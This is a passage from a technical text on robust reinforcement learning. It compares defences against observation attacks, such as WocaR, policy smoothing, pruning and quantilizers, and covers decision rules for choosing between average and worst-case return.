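Alternating training roughly doubles the amount of experience needed, because the adversary needs its own. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, avoid this with a method called WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning). It estimates the worst-case value from the experience that the policy has already collected. For a fixed policy, the worst-case value of action a in state s satisfies

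Q(s, a) = E[r + γ min over a′ in A(s′) of Q(s′, a′)]

where A(s′) contains the actions that some permitted reading could make the policy take in the next state. Suppose steering left is worth 80 there, going straight 70 and steering right 10. If false readings can make the policy steer left or go straight but never right, the calculation uses 70.

Computing A(s′) exactly is too hard for a neural policy, so WocaR uses the same kind of output bounds as SA-PPO to find a set that contains A(s′) but may be larger. The exact worst-case value over this set would be a lower bound on the true worst-case value. WocaR trains a network to approximate it, so the estimate guides training but is not a guaranteed bound. On two robots, the estimate rose and fell with the return under the strongest attack.

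WocaR then adds two terms to the ordinary training loss. One favours actions with a high worst-case value, and its weight sets the balance between clean and worst-case return. The other penalises changes of action, as SA-PPO does, but multiplies the penalty in each state by the gap between the values of the best and worst actions. In Pong, this gap is large when the ball is about to reach the paddle and small when little depends on the next move, so the policy can remain sensitive in states where a changed action does little harm.

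Liang and colleagues compared WocaR with SA-DQN and RADIAL, which trains on a loss built from bounds on the network's outputs. They used three attacks, which could change each pixel by up to 3/255. Each cell gives the score without an attack, then the lowest score under attack.

| Game | DQN | SA-DQN | RADIAL | WocaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / −21 | 21 / 18.7 | 21 / 13.2 | 21 / 19.7 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 / 0 | 1,245 / 489 | 1,178 / 508 | 1,220 / 754 |

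Without an attack, the three robust policies (SA-DQN, RADIAL and WocaR) scored no lower than DQN in Pong and 5 to 10 per cent lower in BankHeist. In BankHeist, SA-DQN and RADIAL scored 21 to 117 points below WocaR under the two simpler attacks, and fell far behind it only under PA-AD, which plans over the whole episode. This fits the explanation that smoothing a network's responses leaves risky behaviour in place. Training took about 35 hours for SA-DQN, 17 for RADIAL and 18 for WocaR.

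On three robot tasks, WocaR needed half as many training steps as RADIAL and ATLA, and on Ant it needed three-quarters as many as the other methods. On the walking robot, it earned 20 per cent more reward under the strongest attack than a version of ATLA trained against PA-AD. The ATLA robot learned to hop on one leg, while the WocaR robot lowered its body. Liang and colleagues suspect that the hopping was a response to one particular attacker. A low stance should help against many kinds of disturbance.

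### Adjusting the strength of the attack

An adversary of fixed strength can also be too strong for an agent to learn from. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a narrow bridge. An agent can recover from almost any false reading away from the bridge, but the same false reading on the bridge can make crossing impossible even for a perfectly prepared agent. An agent trained with strong attacks near the bridge learns to take another route if one exists, but otherwise learns only that no action succeeds.

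The paper therefore lets the strength of the attack vary from state to state. Let Q₁ be the best achievable value of an action with no attack, and Q₀ the best achievable value under the strongest attack in the permitted set. An attack is α-reward-preserving if a policy adapted to it can still achieve at least

Q₀ + α(Q₁ − Q₀)

If Q₁ is 100, Q₀ is 20 and α is 0.6, the attack must leave a value of at least 68 achievable. This minimum is 20 + 0.6 × (100 − 20), because α applies to the gap between the two values.

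The expression equals αQ₁ + (1 − α)Q₀, the same kind of weighted sum that Xu and Mannor maximise. Apart from a correction term, training under these attacks favours a safer action when its worst-case gain exceeds α/(1 − α) times the clean return it gives up. For the car on the bend, the wide line earns 20 points less clean return than the close line but 50 points more in the worst case, so the policy should choose the wide line only when α is below about 0.71.

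Neither value is known for a neural policy. The method trains networks to predict the return of a slightly older copy of the policy under attacks of different sizes. At each step, it finds the largest of 40 candidate sizes that keeps the predicted return above the required minimum. It then picks a random attack size near that one, so that the predictions also cover weaker and stronger attacks.

The experiments started from a trained HalfCheetah policy and used three training runs per setting. Policies trained at one fixed attack size did well at that size and poorly at others. Drawing the size at random from the whole range protected policies against more attack sizes. Reward-preserving training with α = 0.6 gave higher reward than training with random sizes, both without an attack and at every attack size. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 all worked well. The paper reports the same pattern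 for other ways of choosing the attack direction, but only on this robot, and it has not yet tested attacks on the dynamics.

### Charging for information

A policy cannot react to details that never reach it. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, train policies that use as few bits of information from their observations as possible. An encoder φ turns each state into a compact code z, and the policy sees only the code. A second network, m, predicts the next code from the current code and action. The policy then maximises the total of an adjusted reward,

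r − λ[log φ(z′ | s′) − log m(z′ | z, a)]

where s′ is the next state, z′ is its code and λ is the price per bit. The first logarithm charges the policy for the information in the code, and the second refunds whatever the policy could have predicted.

Suppose the encoder assigns a definite code to each state. An observation then takes three bits if m gave its code a probability of 1/8, one bit if m gave it a probability of 1/2, and no bits if m predicted it with certainty. When a car is in the middle of an empty lane, its next position is easy to predict, so observing it takes almost no bits. Earlier methods counted the bits for each observation separately, with no reduction for predictable ones. On a walking robot limited to 0.3 bits per observation, the new method scored 3,562, a method with a recurrent memory scored 1,978, and two methods without memory scored about 530.

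The penalty on information also changes the path a policy takes. In a driving simulation, policies with a tight limit on bits overtook fewer cars and stayed more than 30 metres behind the car in front, because driving closer required more bits. They chose something like the wide line even though they were trained without an adversary.

Eysenbach and colleagues then used a gradient search to attack policies for Ant. In one test the adversary slightly altered the robot's true state, and in another it altered every observation. Policies that used fewer bits received more reward under strong attacks of both kinds. Altering the true state flipped the robot over when its policy used three or more bits per observation, but robots whose policies used fewer bits stayed upright. Those policies also performed better with heavier bodies, lower friction and missing observations, which they could replace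 with their own predictions.

Compression does not guarantee robustness, because a policy can use its few bits on a fragile cue. In the betting game, the agent that averages 900 weak cues needs only one bit, the sign of the average. The agent that follows the strong cue also needs one bit, so a penalty per bit treats the two agents alike, though an adversary ruins only the first. The argument for compression is stronger for random faults, since a random fault will probably hit something the policy ignores.

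The paper also proves that a policy using little information can act almost as well when it relies entirely on its own predictions instead of observations. If the policy uses C nats of information per episode (a nat is about 1.4 bits), it loses at most √(C/2) times the highest possible return by doing so. The bound guarantees nothing once C reaches 2, and a policy that uses 0.3 bits per observation reaches that point within ten observations.

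Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that compressed policies, which use few bits of information, often get less reward on the training task, and they think this trade-off is probably unavoidable. They do not claim that compression is the best way to make policies robust, and they did not compare it with SA-PPO or ATLA.

### Removing connections from the network

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, usually to make the network smaller and faster. In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) argue that it also makes policies less sensitive. They start from Zhang and colleagues' bound on the loss under attack and limit the change in action probabilities by a number L, which is the overall size of the weights in each layer, multiplied across layers. Setting a weight to zero can never increase L, so it cannot increase the bound either.

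The title claims more than the theorem proves, because the upper limit L can fall while the policy's true sensitivity rises. Suppose a network passes a reading x along two paths, with weights of 1 and −1, and adds the results. The output is always 0, so no false reading can change it. Pruning the second path lowers L, but the output becomes x, so any error in the reading appears in the output.

Pedley and colleagues also bound the regret under attack, which is how far the pruned policy's return under attack falls below a comparison policy's return without an attack. This regret is at most the sum of three terms.

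- The clean regret of the unpruned policy, which measures how good it was to begin with.
- A loss from pruning, proportional to the size of the removed weights and to how strongly the policy's outputs depend on its weights.
- A robustness gap, proportional to the pruned network's L and to the budget ε.

Pruning more weights increases the second term and decreases the third, so an intermediate amount of pruning should work best. Pruning the smallest weights first keeps the second term low.

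Experiments compared policies pruned during training with the SA-PPO penalty to unpruned policies trained the same way. The best balance came from removing 30 to 50 per cent of the weights on Hopper and Walker2d, and 50 to 70 per cent on HalfCheetah. Return under attack was then 1.1 to 1.6 times that of the unpruned policies. On HalfCheetah, clean return held up until about 70 per cent of the weights had been removed.

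On Walker2d, return under attack collapsed when pruning went beyond 50 per cent. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits only the gap between return with and without an attack. That gap can be small for a policy that can no longer walk, because its return is low even without an attack. Pruning helped most against the MAD and robust Sarsa attacks and less reliably against an attack guided by the policy's value estimate. The tests did not include a learned adversary, which was often the most damaging attack in earlier experiments on these robots.

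### Averaging over added noise

Smoothing, in which the policy adds Gaussian noise to each reading before it acts, is a defence as well as a way to obtain certificates. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proved a guarantee for whole episodes. If the smoothed policy succeeds with probability p when nothing interferes, then under attack it succeeds with probability at least

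Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and B is the adversary's budget, which limits the Euclidean length of all its disturbances over the episode taken together. The adversary can react to everything that has happened so far and save its budget for critical moments.

Suppose a smoothed policy wins 99 per cent of games and σ is 0.2. It is then guaranteed to win at least 91 per cent under any attack with B = 0.2, and at least 63 per cent with B = 0.4. The simpler calculation from total variation guarantees 61 per cent for B = 0.2. Its bound is lower because it subtracts the same amount however often the policy wins, as if the adversary could always turn the full shift in probability into losses.

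These budgets are small for images. Changing every pixel of one 84 × 84 screen by 1/255 produces a perturbation of length 0.33, and altering more screens increases that length. Kumar and colleagues shortened Pong to a single point, about 100 steps, because the certificates did not extend well to full games. They also proved that the bound is exact for some task and policy, so a better guarantee would need assumptions about the task.

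The certificates were still useful for small attack budgets. In single-point Pong and cart-pole balancing, the smoothed policy's guaranteed return was higher than an undefended policy's measured return under attack. Attacks on the smoothed policies did much less harm than the certificates allow. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificates were loose for these tasks or the attacks were weak, since noise also makes a policy harder to attack.

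Their policies were also trained with noise. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Four robots share one policy and must reach separate goals on an 8 × 8 grid without blocking one another. Each robot sees only the 5 × 5 cells around it. Ahmed measured the share of robots that reached their goals, both without interference and in the worst of 21 attack and noise settings. The certified radius in the table is how far, on average, a reading can move without changing the most probable action of a smoothed version of the policy.

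| Training | Clean success | Worst setting | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 95.8% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Adversarial training | 96.7% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Adversarial training, smoothness added afterwards | 57.5% | 0.8% | 0.207 |
| Adversarial training, smoothness added in further practice | 95.0% | 77.5% | 0.141 |

Ahmed's adversarial training combined an SA-PPO penalty with attacks computed from a frozen copy of the ordinary policy. When he let the attacker change along with the policy, the policy soon stopped exploring. He kept the version of the policy that succeeded most often under attack, because the version that succeeded most often without attacks tended to be more fragile.

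The last two rows both use a training term that enlarges the certified radius. In the third row, a new policy learned from recorded episodes of the adversarially trained one. It matched that policy almost perfectly on the recordings, but when it acted in the environment it reached situations missing from the recordings, and its clean success fell by 39 percentage points. In the fourth row, the policy continued training in the environment with a small smoothness term, so it learned from the situations its own behaviour produced.

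The policies in the table run without added noise. In a separate test, Ahmed added noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to the readings at run time, as the certificate requires, and clean success fell to about 65 per cent for all the policies. The certified radius therefore applies to the noisy version of each policy, which he advises against using, and the policy with the largest radius was the worst to deploy.

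The scores under attack are less certain. Ahmed reports that ordinary PPO scored 2.5 per cent under a one-step gradient attack with a budget of 0.20. With the same budget, it scored 72.5 per cent under a ten-step search from five starting points, although a longer search should do at least as much damage. The best defended policy scored 82.5 per cent under the ten-step search, 10 points above ordinary PPO, compared with a 75-point advantage under the one-step attack. Both tests rank the methods in the same order, but a better attack could lower any of the scores.

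## Choosing between average return and worst-case return

A designer who has trained several policies must choose one to deploy. In the HalfCheetah scores that Li and colleagues published, for example, ordinary PPO earned 5,048 without an attack and −213 under the strongest attack. Under the same two conditions, max-min training earned 1,412 and 1,079, and BARPO earned 4,837 and 3,181.

### A break-even attack rate

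Suppose an attacker disturbs a share p of episodes at full strength and leaves the rest alone. A policy with clean return C and attacked return W then earns on average

(1 − p)C + pW

BARPO does better than ordinary PPO when

(1 − p) × 4,837 + p × 3,181 > (1 − p) × 5,048 + p × (−213)

Collecting the attacked returns on the left and the clean returns on the right gives

3,394p > 211(1 − p)

so p must exceed 211/(211 + 3,394), or 5.9 per cent. The break-even rate is always the clean return given up, divided by the sum of that loss and the gain under attack. Max-min training gives up 3,636 points to gain 1,292, so it beats ordinary PPO only if p exceeds 3,636/4,928, or 74 per cent. It never beats BARPO, which earns more in both conditions.

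The break-even rate of 5.9 per cent is imprecise. PPO's clean return had a standard deviation of 526 over 50 episodes, so the difference of 211 points has a standard error of about 76. That alone puts the break-even rate anywhere from 2 to 10 per cent, and variation between training runs would widen the range. A better attack could also raise the break-even rate. It would be 15 per cent if an attack cut BARPO's return to 1,000 without lowering PPO's any further.

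On Hopper and Walker2d, BARPO beat ordinary PPO both with and without an attack, so it is the better of the two at any attack rate. On Ant, BARPO breaks even with PPO at an attack rate of 5.7 per cent, but a third policy, SA-PPO, changes the choice. When Li and colleagues trained SA-PPO on Ant, it earned 5,367 without an attack and 2,355 under attack, compared with 5,381 and −3,107 for PPO and 5,024 and 2,825 for BARPO. SA-PPO overtakes PPO at an attack rate of 0.3 per cent, and BARPO overtakes SA-PPO only at 42 per cent. SA-PPO is therefore the best choice on Ant at most plausible attack rates, even though BARPO earns more under attack.

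Ordinary PPO is not really a candidate on HalfCheetah either, because BARPO with κ = 0.1 beat it on both measures, so the designer is left to choose between settings of κ. By the same algebra, κ = 0.1 is the best setting for attack rates below 11 per cent, κ = 0.3 (the BARPO policy above) between 11 and 80 per cent, and κ = 1.0 above 80 per cent.

### How the attacker changes the answer

Li and colleagues describe strong attacks as comparatively rare in practice. Liu and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. An attacker may first have to get past well-protected sensors, which limits how often and how strongly it can attack, and the strongest attack is difficult to learn. The break-even rate can be recalculated for weaker disturbances.

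| Disturbance in a share p of episodes | Ordinary PPO | BARPO | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 4,463 | 4,741 | 43% |
| Critic-based | 3,281 | 4,803 | 12% |
| MAD | 918 | 4,729 | 5% |
| Robust Sarsa | 1,049 | 4,265 | 6% |
| Strongest found for each policy | −213 | 3,181 | 6% |

Two of the simpler attacks give almost the same threshold as the strongest one, so BARPO's advantage does not depend on a perfect attacker. Random noise gives a much higher threshold.

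A more serious difficulty is that p depends on the policy, because attackers choose their targets and gain more from attacking a fragile policy. The strongest attack reduces return per episode by 5,261 points for PPO, 1,656 for BARPO and 333 for the max-min policy. Suppose the attacker gains whatever the policy loses, minus a fixed amount for each attack, and attacks only when the net gain is positive.

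| Cost of an attack | Ordinary PPO | Max-min | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 333 | −213 | 1,079 | 3,181 |
| 333 to 1,656 | −213 | 1,412 | 3,181 |
| 1,656 to 5,261 | −213 | 1,412 | 4,837 |
| Above 5,261 | 5,048 | 1,412 | 4,837 |

Against this attacker, choosing BARPO over PPO either loses 211 points or gains at least 3,394. The designer needs to judge only whether attacking the fragile policy would benefit the attacker, not how often attacks happen. A low past attack rate is weak evidence about this, especially if the policy then in use was harder to attack. Even if max-min training deterred every attack on its own policy, that policy would outperform PPO only if attackers struck PPO in more than 69 per cent of episodes.

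The calculation also assumes that return measures harm. HalfCheetah mainly rewards forward speed, so a return of −213 means little more than running slightly backwards, whereas a real machine out of control could injure someone. If each attacked episode of PPO did extra damage worth 50,000 points, about ten good runs, and the other two policies avoided it, the break-even rate against PPO would fall to 0.4 per cent for BARPO and 6.6 per cent for max-min training. If BARPO did the same damage when attacked, the damage would cancel out of the comparison and its break-even rate would go back to 5.9 per cent. The designer therefore has to find out what each policy does when it fails, and cannot learn this from the return.

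### Five decision rules

Expected return is one of several rules for choosing a policy. The table applies five rules to the three HalfCheetah policies, using two attack rates for the first rule. Higher values are better for every rule except regret.

| Rule | Ordinary PPO | Max-min | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return, p = 1% | 4,995 | 1,409 | 4,820 |
| Expected return, p = 10% | 4,522 | 1,379 | 4,671 |
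| Maximin: worst-case return | −213 | 1,079 | 3,181 |
| Hurwicz: equal weight on best and worst case | 2,418 | 1,246 | 4,009 |
| Minimax regret: largest regret | 3,394 | 3,636 | 211 |
| Clean return, with a floor of 1,000 under attack | Excluded | 1,412 | 4,837 |

Choosing a policy by its expected return assumes that the designer can put a probability on each case and that good episodes make up for bad ones. A rough estimate of the probability of an attack may be enough, because the designer needs to know only whether it is above or below the break-even rate, at which the two policies have the same expected return. This may answer critics of the rule, who point out that nobody knows the probability of an attack that has never happened.

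Maximin picks the policy with the highest worst-case return, as if an attacker were present in every episode, so it needs no probabilities. Xu and Mannor object that it can select a policy that is mediocre in every case, that its choice depends heavily on which cases the designer includes, often by an ad hoc criterion, and that it ignores how well the policy does on the designer's best guess. A hypothetical policy that earned 3,200 in both conditions would beat BARPO under this rule, although it gives up 1,637 points of clean return to gain 19 points under attack. The rule's defenders can reply that the worst case is what happens against a permanent and capable opponent, though that assumption fits a competitive game better than a factory robot.

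The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that gives a weight α to a policy's best case and 1 − α to its worst. With only two cases, the sum has the same form as expected return, and ordinary PPO scores higher than BARPO only if α exceeds 94 per cent. The weight expresses optimism rather than a probability, and an obvious objection is that it depends only on the designer's temperament. Xu and Mannor agree that there is generally no good way to fix such a weight in advance. They instead compute the whole frontier and let the decision maker choose after seeing what each step along it sacrifices. With more than two cases, Hurwicz's rule also ignores everything between the extremes, including the weak attacks that a policy may face most often.

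Minimax regret compares each policy's return with that of the best available policy, both with and without an attack. PPO is best without an attack and BARPO is best with one. BARPO's maximum regret is therefore 211, and PPO's is 3,394. The max-min policy has the largest, 3,636, because it earns so little without an attack. This rule assumes that the designer minds missed opportunities as much as losses.

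The best-known flaw of minimax regret is that adding an option it rejects can change which option it selects. Suppose the list also included an invented policy that earns 9,000 without an attack and −10,000 with one. The rule rejects this policy because its largest regret is 13,181. But every other policy's clean return falls short of 9,000, which raises the largest regret to 4,163 for BARPO and 3,952 for PPO, so the rule switches to PPO. One reply is that the new policy is informative because it shows that much higher clean returns are possible. This reply works only if the list consists of policies the designer would seriously consider.

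The last rule excludes any policy whose attacked return is below a floor, then picks the one with the highest clean return among the rest. It assumes that a loss of return is tolerable unless it takes the policy below the floor. For any floor from just above −213 up to 3,181, the rule picks BARPO. Critics object to the sharp cutoff, since a floor of 1,000 would exclude a policy that earned 999 under attack, however high its clean return. In some applications, however, an external requirement sets the floor, such as a legal limit or the battery charge a robot needs to get home. A policy can also pass the test because the attack was weak, so only a certificate can confirm that it meets the floor.

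The rules mostly agree here because BARPO is close to the best in both conditions. They disagree when all the candidates are near the frontier. Between κ = 0.3 and κ = 1.0, maximin selects κ = 1.0 because its return under attack is 255 points higher, while minimax regret selects κ = 0.3 because its clean return is 994 points higher.

### Quantilizers and errors in the reward

All five rules rely on the reward being correct. If the reward leaves something out, a policy that maximises it may do harm in every episode, even without an attacker. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation, proposed quantilizers to limit this harm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the distribution of actions people would take. It ranks these actions by expected reward and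 picks at random from the top share q. With q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser over the actions in that distribution.

Let D(a) be the trusted probability of action a, and Q(a) the quantilizer's. The actions in the top share have a total probability of q under D. The quantilizer keeps their relative frequencies but has to make them add up to 1, so it divides each by q. An action at the cut-off may get less, and all lower-ranked actions get 0. So for every action

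Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be any hidden cost that is never negative. Then

Σₐ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σₐ D(a)c(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the trusted distribution's, even if nobody knows what the cost is.

Suppose the trusted distribution is a record of 1,000 human drives, all equally likely. In one of them, the driver saved time with a manoeuvre that wrecked a stranger's car, doing 500 units of damage that the reward omits. The other drives did no damage, so the human average is 0.5 units per drive. If the damaging drive has the highest reward, a maximiser repeats it every time, doing 500 units of damage per drive. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks it once in a hundred drives on average, so its average damage is 5 units per drive, exactly ten times the human average.

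No other rule can guarantee more reward than a quantilizer under the same limit on hidden cost. If a rule made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the trusted distribution does, an adversary could break the limit by placing the entire hidden cost on that action. A quantilizer stays within the limit and puts as much probability as it can on the actions with the highest reward. The same adversary defeats an agent that maximises a weighted sum of reward and resemblance to human behaviour. *When to use quantilization* points out that such an agent tends to settle on one fixed action, which may carry unlimited hidden cost.

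Choosing q also trades average return against worst-case return. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the guarantee as the expected stated reward minus k/q, where k is the largest expected loss under the trusted distribution. The figures below assume that the rewards of the trusted actions are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that k is 2.

| q | Average stated reward | Most hidden cost | Guaranteed net reward |
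|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 4 | 71 |
| 0.2 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 20 | 75 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 200 | −100.5 |

In this example the best value is q = √(k/50), or 0.2. If k were 50 or more, imitation would give the best guarantee.

A quantilizer guards against a reward that overstates how good an action is, provided that the trusted policy rarely causes the harm the reward overlooks. The adversary in the proof chooses the hidden cost but does not alter the readings. If an attacker falsifies a reading, the quantilizer ranks actions for the wrong situation. The bound still gives some protection for a single decision, since the expected cost is at most 1/q times what the trusted policy would incur after the same false reading, but this protection is weak if the trusted policy is itself easy to fool.

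The bound also weakens when an agent makes many decisions. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Three choices with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions 1,000 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. If each action causes harm separately, the factor in the bound is still 10, but if the harm comes from the combination, it can be 1,000.

Hidden benefits cause a different problem. If one human drive in the record has a hidden cost of 500 and another has a hidden benefit of 500, the two average to zero, but a quantilizer may keep the first and drop the second. Carey shows that if hidden effects can be good or bad without limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If harms are limited and benefits are not, either imitation or plain maximisation has a better guarantee than anything in between.

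Carey tested quantilizers by training networks on the highest-scoring share of human demonstrations in three simulated tasks, each with a flawed reward. A hopping robot, for instance, was rewarded for leaning forward, although the designer wanted it to travel. Agents that maximised the flawed reward scored well on it but badly on the true goal, and the quantilizers outperformed them on that goal in all three tasks. With q = 0.01, the hopping robot clearly beat plain imitation, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task in which the guarantee applied.

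### Switching policies during use

A designer who doesn't know the attack rate could let the system learn it. Liu and colleagues train a small set of non-dominated policies in advance. The system draws one policy at random before each episode, and afterwards it adjusts the probability of drawing each policy according to the reward.

They measure success by regret. In episode t the attacker uses νᵗ and the system uses πᵗ. After T episodes,

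Regret(T) = max over π in Π of Σₜ [J(π, νᵗ) − J(πᵗ, νᵗ)]

where Π is the set of all possible policies. The comparison is with the best single policy, chosen in hindsight. Suppose 900 of 1,000 HalfCheetah episodes are quiet and 100 are under full attack. Using BARPO throughout would average 4,671 and using PPO throughout 4,522. A system that tossed a coin between them before each episode would average 4,597, a regret of about 75 points per episode. If total regret grows more slowly than T, the regret per episode shrinks towards zero, and the system eventually does about as well as if the designer had known the best policy from the start.

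No method can guarantee this efficiently for the full set of policies. Liu and colleagues prove it with a task that works like a combination lock. At each step the agent must take the correct action or lose its chance of a reward, which comes only at the end. The attacker replaces every reading with the same uninformative one. The agent then has to search through the possible action sequences, of which there are about a million with two actions and 20 steps. The argument requires the correct action to vary from step to step, a condition the written proof leaves out. The attack depends on making very different states look alike, so the result may not apply if the attacker can change readings only slightly and the task itself changes smoothly. Liu and colleagues leave that case open.

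With a finite set of K policies, the problem becomes a standard one called the adversarial bandit, after slot machines whose payouts an opponent controls. A known algorithm, EXP3, starts with equal probabilities. After each episode it divides the reward by the probability of having drawn that policy, so that policies it seldom draws get a fair estimate, and then shifts probability towards the policies with the highest estimated totals. For episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret per episode is at most

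2H√(K log K / T) + gap

The gap is the largest amount by which the best policy in the small set can fall short of the best policy overall, whatever the attacker. With five policies, the first term is 20 per cent of the highest possible return after 800 episodes and falls to 5 per cent after about 13,000. Adding policies narrows the gap but slows learning.

The training method builds the set by repeatedly searching for the policy and attacker that give the largest improvement over the policies already found. Liu and colleagues prove that an exact version of this method brings the gap below any chosen level after finitely many additions. They also give a two-state task in which any set of fewer than 2ᴴ policies leaves a gap of at least a quarter of one step's reward. This bound is small relative to the reward for a whole episode, which can reach H.

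The experiments used five policies for each of the four simulated robots. Each table cell shows the return without an attack, then the lowest return across four attacks. WocaR is a single fixed policy. The middle column shows the results of applying the same switching to three older policies, including WocaR.

| Robot | WocaR alone | Switching among older policies | Switching among the new set |
|---|---|---|---|
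| Hopper | 3,616 / 2,390 | 3,624 / 2,442 | 3,652 / 2,526 |
| Walker2d | 4,156 / 2,722 | 4,193 / 3,158 | 6,319 / 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 / 4,269 | 6,294 / 4,328 | 7,095 / 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 / 3,164 | 5,617 / 3,246 | 5,769 / 4,312 |

Switching by itself added little, so most of the improvement comes from having better policies to switch between. Liu and colleagues suspect that older methods often get stuck in training. They point to WocaR's Hopper runs under the PA-AD attack. The best run scored 3,284, higher than the new method's best, but the median run scored only 2,579. The largest gain, on Walker2d under PA-AD, is uncertain because the paper gives the new method's score as 5,803 in one place and 4,239 in another table. That table also gives 4,239 for WocaR's best run, so one of the entries is probably a copying error. Even 4,239 would be well above the older policies' scores.

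The scores describe the system after it has adapted, and the clean and attacked returns may come from different members of the set. Finding the best member took up to 800 episodes, during which the system received less reward. On Ant, Liu and colleagues also switched the strongest attack on and off, either at regular intervals or at random. The adaptive system had a higher average reward than two fixed policies in every version of this test. Sets of three policies beat the older methods under the strongest attack, and sets of seven did even better. Training took about twice as long as for the older methods.

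None of these attackers tried to exploit the adaptation. As with opponent modelling in games, an attacker could wait until the system favoured a fragile policy and then attack. The regret bound would still hold, but it compares the system only with the best single policy over the whole period, so it allows heavy losses right after the attack starts. Adaptation also needs a trustworthy reward signal.

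### When one bad episode is too many

Learning from rewards doesn't help if the first failure is unacceptable, because the system can learn that a policy is fragile only when an attack succeeds. A system that starts out equally likely to choose each of five policies uses the most fragile one in about a fifth of its early episodes, and a robot destroyed in one of them can't use what it learned. A designer can exclude every policy whose return under attack is below a floor, but this also removes much of the benefit of switching. With a floor of 3,000 on HalfCheetah, only κ = 0.3 and κ = 1.0 remain of the policies discussed here, and switching between them gains at most 255 points under attack.

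Expected return is misleading here too. If attackers target one episode in a thousand, ordinary PPO beats BARPO by a wide margin under the break-even rule, but the chance of at least one attack over 1,000 episodes is 63 per cent.

Another approach judges a policy by a low quantile of its returns, such as the level it exceeds in 99 per cent of episodes. Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016), in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a service company that wants to keep 99 per cent of its customers as satisfied as possible, rather than to maximise average satisfaction. They show that the problem reduces to a series of ordinary planning problems. In each one, the planner in effect finds the policy most likely to reach a target return, then raises or lowers the target. *Quantile Maximization* presents maximin as the extreme case, in which only the lowest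 quantile counts.

On HalfCheetah, this criterion favours BARPO over ordinary PPO even without an attacker. PPO's clean return varies much more from episode to episode, with a standard deviation of 526 compared with 99 for BARPO. If returns are roughly normal, PPO exceeds about 4,370 in nine episodes out of ten and BARPO exceeds about 4,710. But the criterion does not account for how low returns fall below the chosen quantile. A policy judged by its 1 per cent quantile can fail completely in one episode out of 200 without affecting its score.

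Average returns under attack also hide bad episodes. BARPO's average of 3,181 has a standard deviation of 1,593. The max-min policy's lowest average, 1,079, has a standard deviation of only 48, but under the PA-AD attack it averaged 1,216 with a standard deviation of 458, so the attack with the lowest average did not produce the worst episodes. Again assuming normal returns, the worst 5 per cent of episodes under PA-AD fall below about 560 for BARPO and 460 for the max-min policy, and the worst 1 per cent fall below about −520 and 150. BARPO's average under attack is almost three times as high, yet a designer who cares only about the worst episode in a hundred might choose the max-min policy. These tail figures depend on the assumed distribution, because fifty episodes are far too few to measure such rare outcomes directly.

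A certificate helps only if it covers the right quantity. A certificate on expected return allows some disastrous episodes as long as the others make up for them. The smoothing guarantee for whole episodes limits the probability of failure but does not reduce it to zero. If even one failure is unacceptable, the designer needs a proof that covers every episode, or a safeguard outside the policy, such as a barrier at the edge of the roof.
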